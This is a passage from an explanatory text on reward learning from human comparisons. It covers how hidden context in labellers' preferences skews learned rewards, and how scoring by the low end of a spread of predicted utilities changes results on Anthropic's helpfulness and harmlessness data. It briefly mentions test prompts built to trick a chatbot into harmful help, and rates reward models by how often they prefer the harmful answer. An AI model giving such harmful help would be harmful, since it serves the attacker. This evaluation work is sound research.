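| 3 | 1.5% | 0.02 |

The average utility falls from the first step while the learned reward rises. Users label honestly, and collecting more labels would not change the result. If each user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, people with strong preferences answer more consistently. This shrinks the learned gap to 0.34 but doesn't reverse it, because a user who gains 10 units still casts only one vote.

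As in the comparison of DPO and IPO, the learned reward ranks answers by their average win rate (the Borda count of voting theory) if labellers see all pairs equally often. With more than two answers, this ranking can differ from what the majority prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it can also differ from the ranking by average utility, even if a majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. They also prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, since comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

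Their synthetic test shows the effect with options between 0 and 1. An option *a* below 0.8 is worth *a* to every labeller. At 0.8 or above, it is worth 2*a* to half the labellers and 0 to the rest. Option 1.0 has an average utility of 1 and option 0.7 has 0.7, but option 0.7 ranks higher because it has the higher win rate. Counting ties as half a win, option 1.0 wins 100% of comparisons among the first half of labellers and 10% among the second, averaging 55%. Option 0.7 wins 70% and 90%, averaging 80%. The rewards they learned in this test closely followed the win rates.

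One remedy is to train the reward model to output a spread of utilities for each answer instead of one number. Developers can then score an answer by the low end of its spread. The experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The hidden context there is the labellers' instructions, which told them to choose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The test prompts were designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

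| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Spread of utilities, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Spread of utilities, low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from using the low end of the spread, since the average did worse than an ordinary reward model. No policy was trained on any of these rewards, so the table doesn't show how they perform under optimisation.

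Scoring by the low end resembles pessimism, but it penalises disagreement between people instead of a shortage of data, so the penalty doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate. That suits harmful requests, where an answer that some labellers find dangerous should lose. In the Pell Grant example, however, the low end for mentioning the grant is −1, so the chatbot would wrongly leave it out, just as it does under ordinary reward training. Disagreement can be a warning or a sign that a minority has a strong need, depending on what people disagree about, and the comparisons don't contain that information.
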